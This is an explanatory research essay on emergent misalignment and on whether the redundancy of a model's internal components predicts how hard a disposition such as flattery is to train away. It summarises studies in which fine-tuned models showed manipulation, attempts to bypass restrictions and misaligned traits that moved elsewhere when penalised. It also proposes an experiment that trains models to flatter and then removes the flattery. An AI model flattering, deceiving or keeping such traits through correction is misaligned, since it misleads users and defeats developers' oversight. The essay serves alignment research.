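Some dispositions appear after very little training. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated prompts too. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier work that found similar directions (patterns of activity that can be stronger or weaker) linked to misalignment in separately fine-tuned models. It was still unknown whether the same components produce the misbehavior in each model. The same paper describes work suggesting that trained refusals can depend on few components.

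*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning changed similar kinds of features across models. Features related to manipulation, sarcasm, role-play and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions became stronger, while those related to refusal, crisis response and empathetic language became weaker. The researchers looked at the features that had changed most and selected about 30 per model for further tests.

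Several components can redundantly produce even a compact representation. Ten attention heads might all write to the same direction, so that losing any one would make little difference. But the later components that use the direction could be a single point of failure. Researchers would therefore find redundancy if they ablated individual heads but not if they erased the direction.

Training can also create a new representation when the old one is penalized. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two studies in which researchers penalized a model during fine-tuning for representing a bad trait in the usual way. In one, the penalty had stopped working by the second pass through the data. In the other, the trait moved to different directions. The 2026 paper's own experiment removed the relevant directions completely instead of penalizing them, and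 the misbehavior had not returned by the second pass.

Ablating the original model wouldn't have revealed those alternatives, because training hadn't built them yet. But the fine-tuning data in these experiments still rewarded the bad behavior, and training designed to remove a trait wouldn't create the same pressure to rebuild it. These results are therefore better evidence about preventing a disposition than about removing an established one.

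### Where a redundancy signal would mislead

Suppose developers want to remove a model's tendency to flatter users. If flattery depends on a single isolated pathway, ablating it will reveal no backup. The pathway could still survive other training as long as the new data doesn't activate it, even though the lack of a backup may lead developers to expect the flattery to fade.

It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a redundant behavior will be hard to train away. Flattery might depend on a dozen heads that can replace one another but that all send their output through one later layer. Ablating the heads would show a lot of redundancy, yet a little training could change that layer enough to stop the flattery. The heads would still be intact, so the developers would then have to check whether the flattery comes back easily.

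A large margin raises both the number of components that researchers can remove before the model stops flattering and the amount of training needed to remove the flattery. The number of components could therefore predict the amount of training needed even if redundancy had no effect on it.

If developers overlook an entrenched tendency to flatter or deceive, it may survive into the finished model. For honesty, the more serious mistake is to assume that redundancy will protect it and then not check whether later training has weakened it.

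### A controlled test

To find out whether redundancy predicts entrenchment, researchers would need dispositions that differ in redundancy but are otherwise as similar as possible. Using flattery as an example, they could proceed as follows:

1. Take many copies of one base model and fine-tune them to flatter, using 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents. At each level, train some copies with dropout and some without, so that redundancy may vary while exposure stays fixed. Use several random seeds.
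2. On new prompts, measure how strongly each copy prefers a flattering answer to a candid one. Compare copies with equal margins.
3. Find the main pathway for flattery in each copy. Ablate it and its possible backups separately and together, then calculate the fraction of excess damage. Check that the backups support flattery more once the main pathway is gone, and repeat the measurement with another ablation method.
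4. Train each copy on the same candid answers with the same settings. Record how many examples it takes to halve the preference for flattery and how many to eliminate it. Train separate copies on unrelated text to see how much of the preference fades by itself.
5. Train the candid copies to flatter again, and compare their progress with that of a base model that never had the disposition.

For the removal step, researchers could adapt a procedure from *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026). The procedure merges the update that made a model misaligned into the model's weights, then uses the same settings to train a new update on an aligned version of the data. Researchers should also repeat the whole test on other dispositions, such as concern for animal welfare, because a result for flattery might not apply to them.

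The redundancy signal would gain support if, among copies with equal margins and equal exposure, flattery took more training to remove from the more redundant ones. The signal would be much less useful if it predicted how hard flattery is to remove only when exposure also varied, since developers could often check the training data instead. Redundancy might also predict how easily flattery returns but not how hard it is to suppress. That would fit the example with a perfect backup, where training changes a shared step and leaves both pathways intact. If redundancy predicted neither, the second part of the original argument would fail even if well-learned behaviors did have more pathways.

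Even if a signal passed this test, developers could instead try to remove the disposition by fine-tuning a copy of the model, which wouldn't risk the original. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, one fine-tuning run to make a model misaligned took roughly 20 to 75 minutes on a single GPU, and the realignment runs used the same settings. Finding a disposition's main pathway and backups would be a research project, since the best-tested search for backups has worked well on only one circuit in GPT-2 small. A trial removal also measures persistence directly, under the kind of training that the developers plan to use.

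Ablation could still be worthwhile if fully removing a behavior took a long and expensive training run, or if developers suspected that a disposition had only been suppressed. But they could also run a short trial, such as training on a hundred candid answers and measuring how far the preference for flattery falls. Measuring redundancy would help only if it improved on predictions made from that trial, the starting margin and the amount of exposure.
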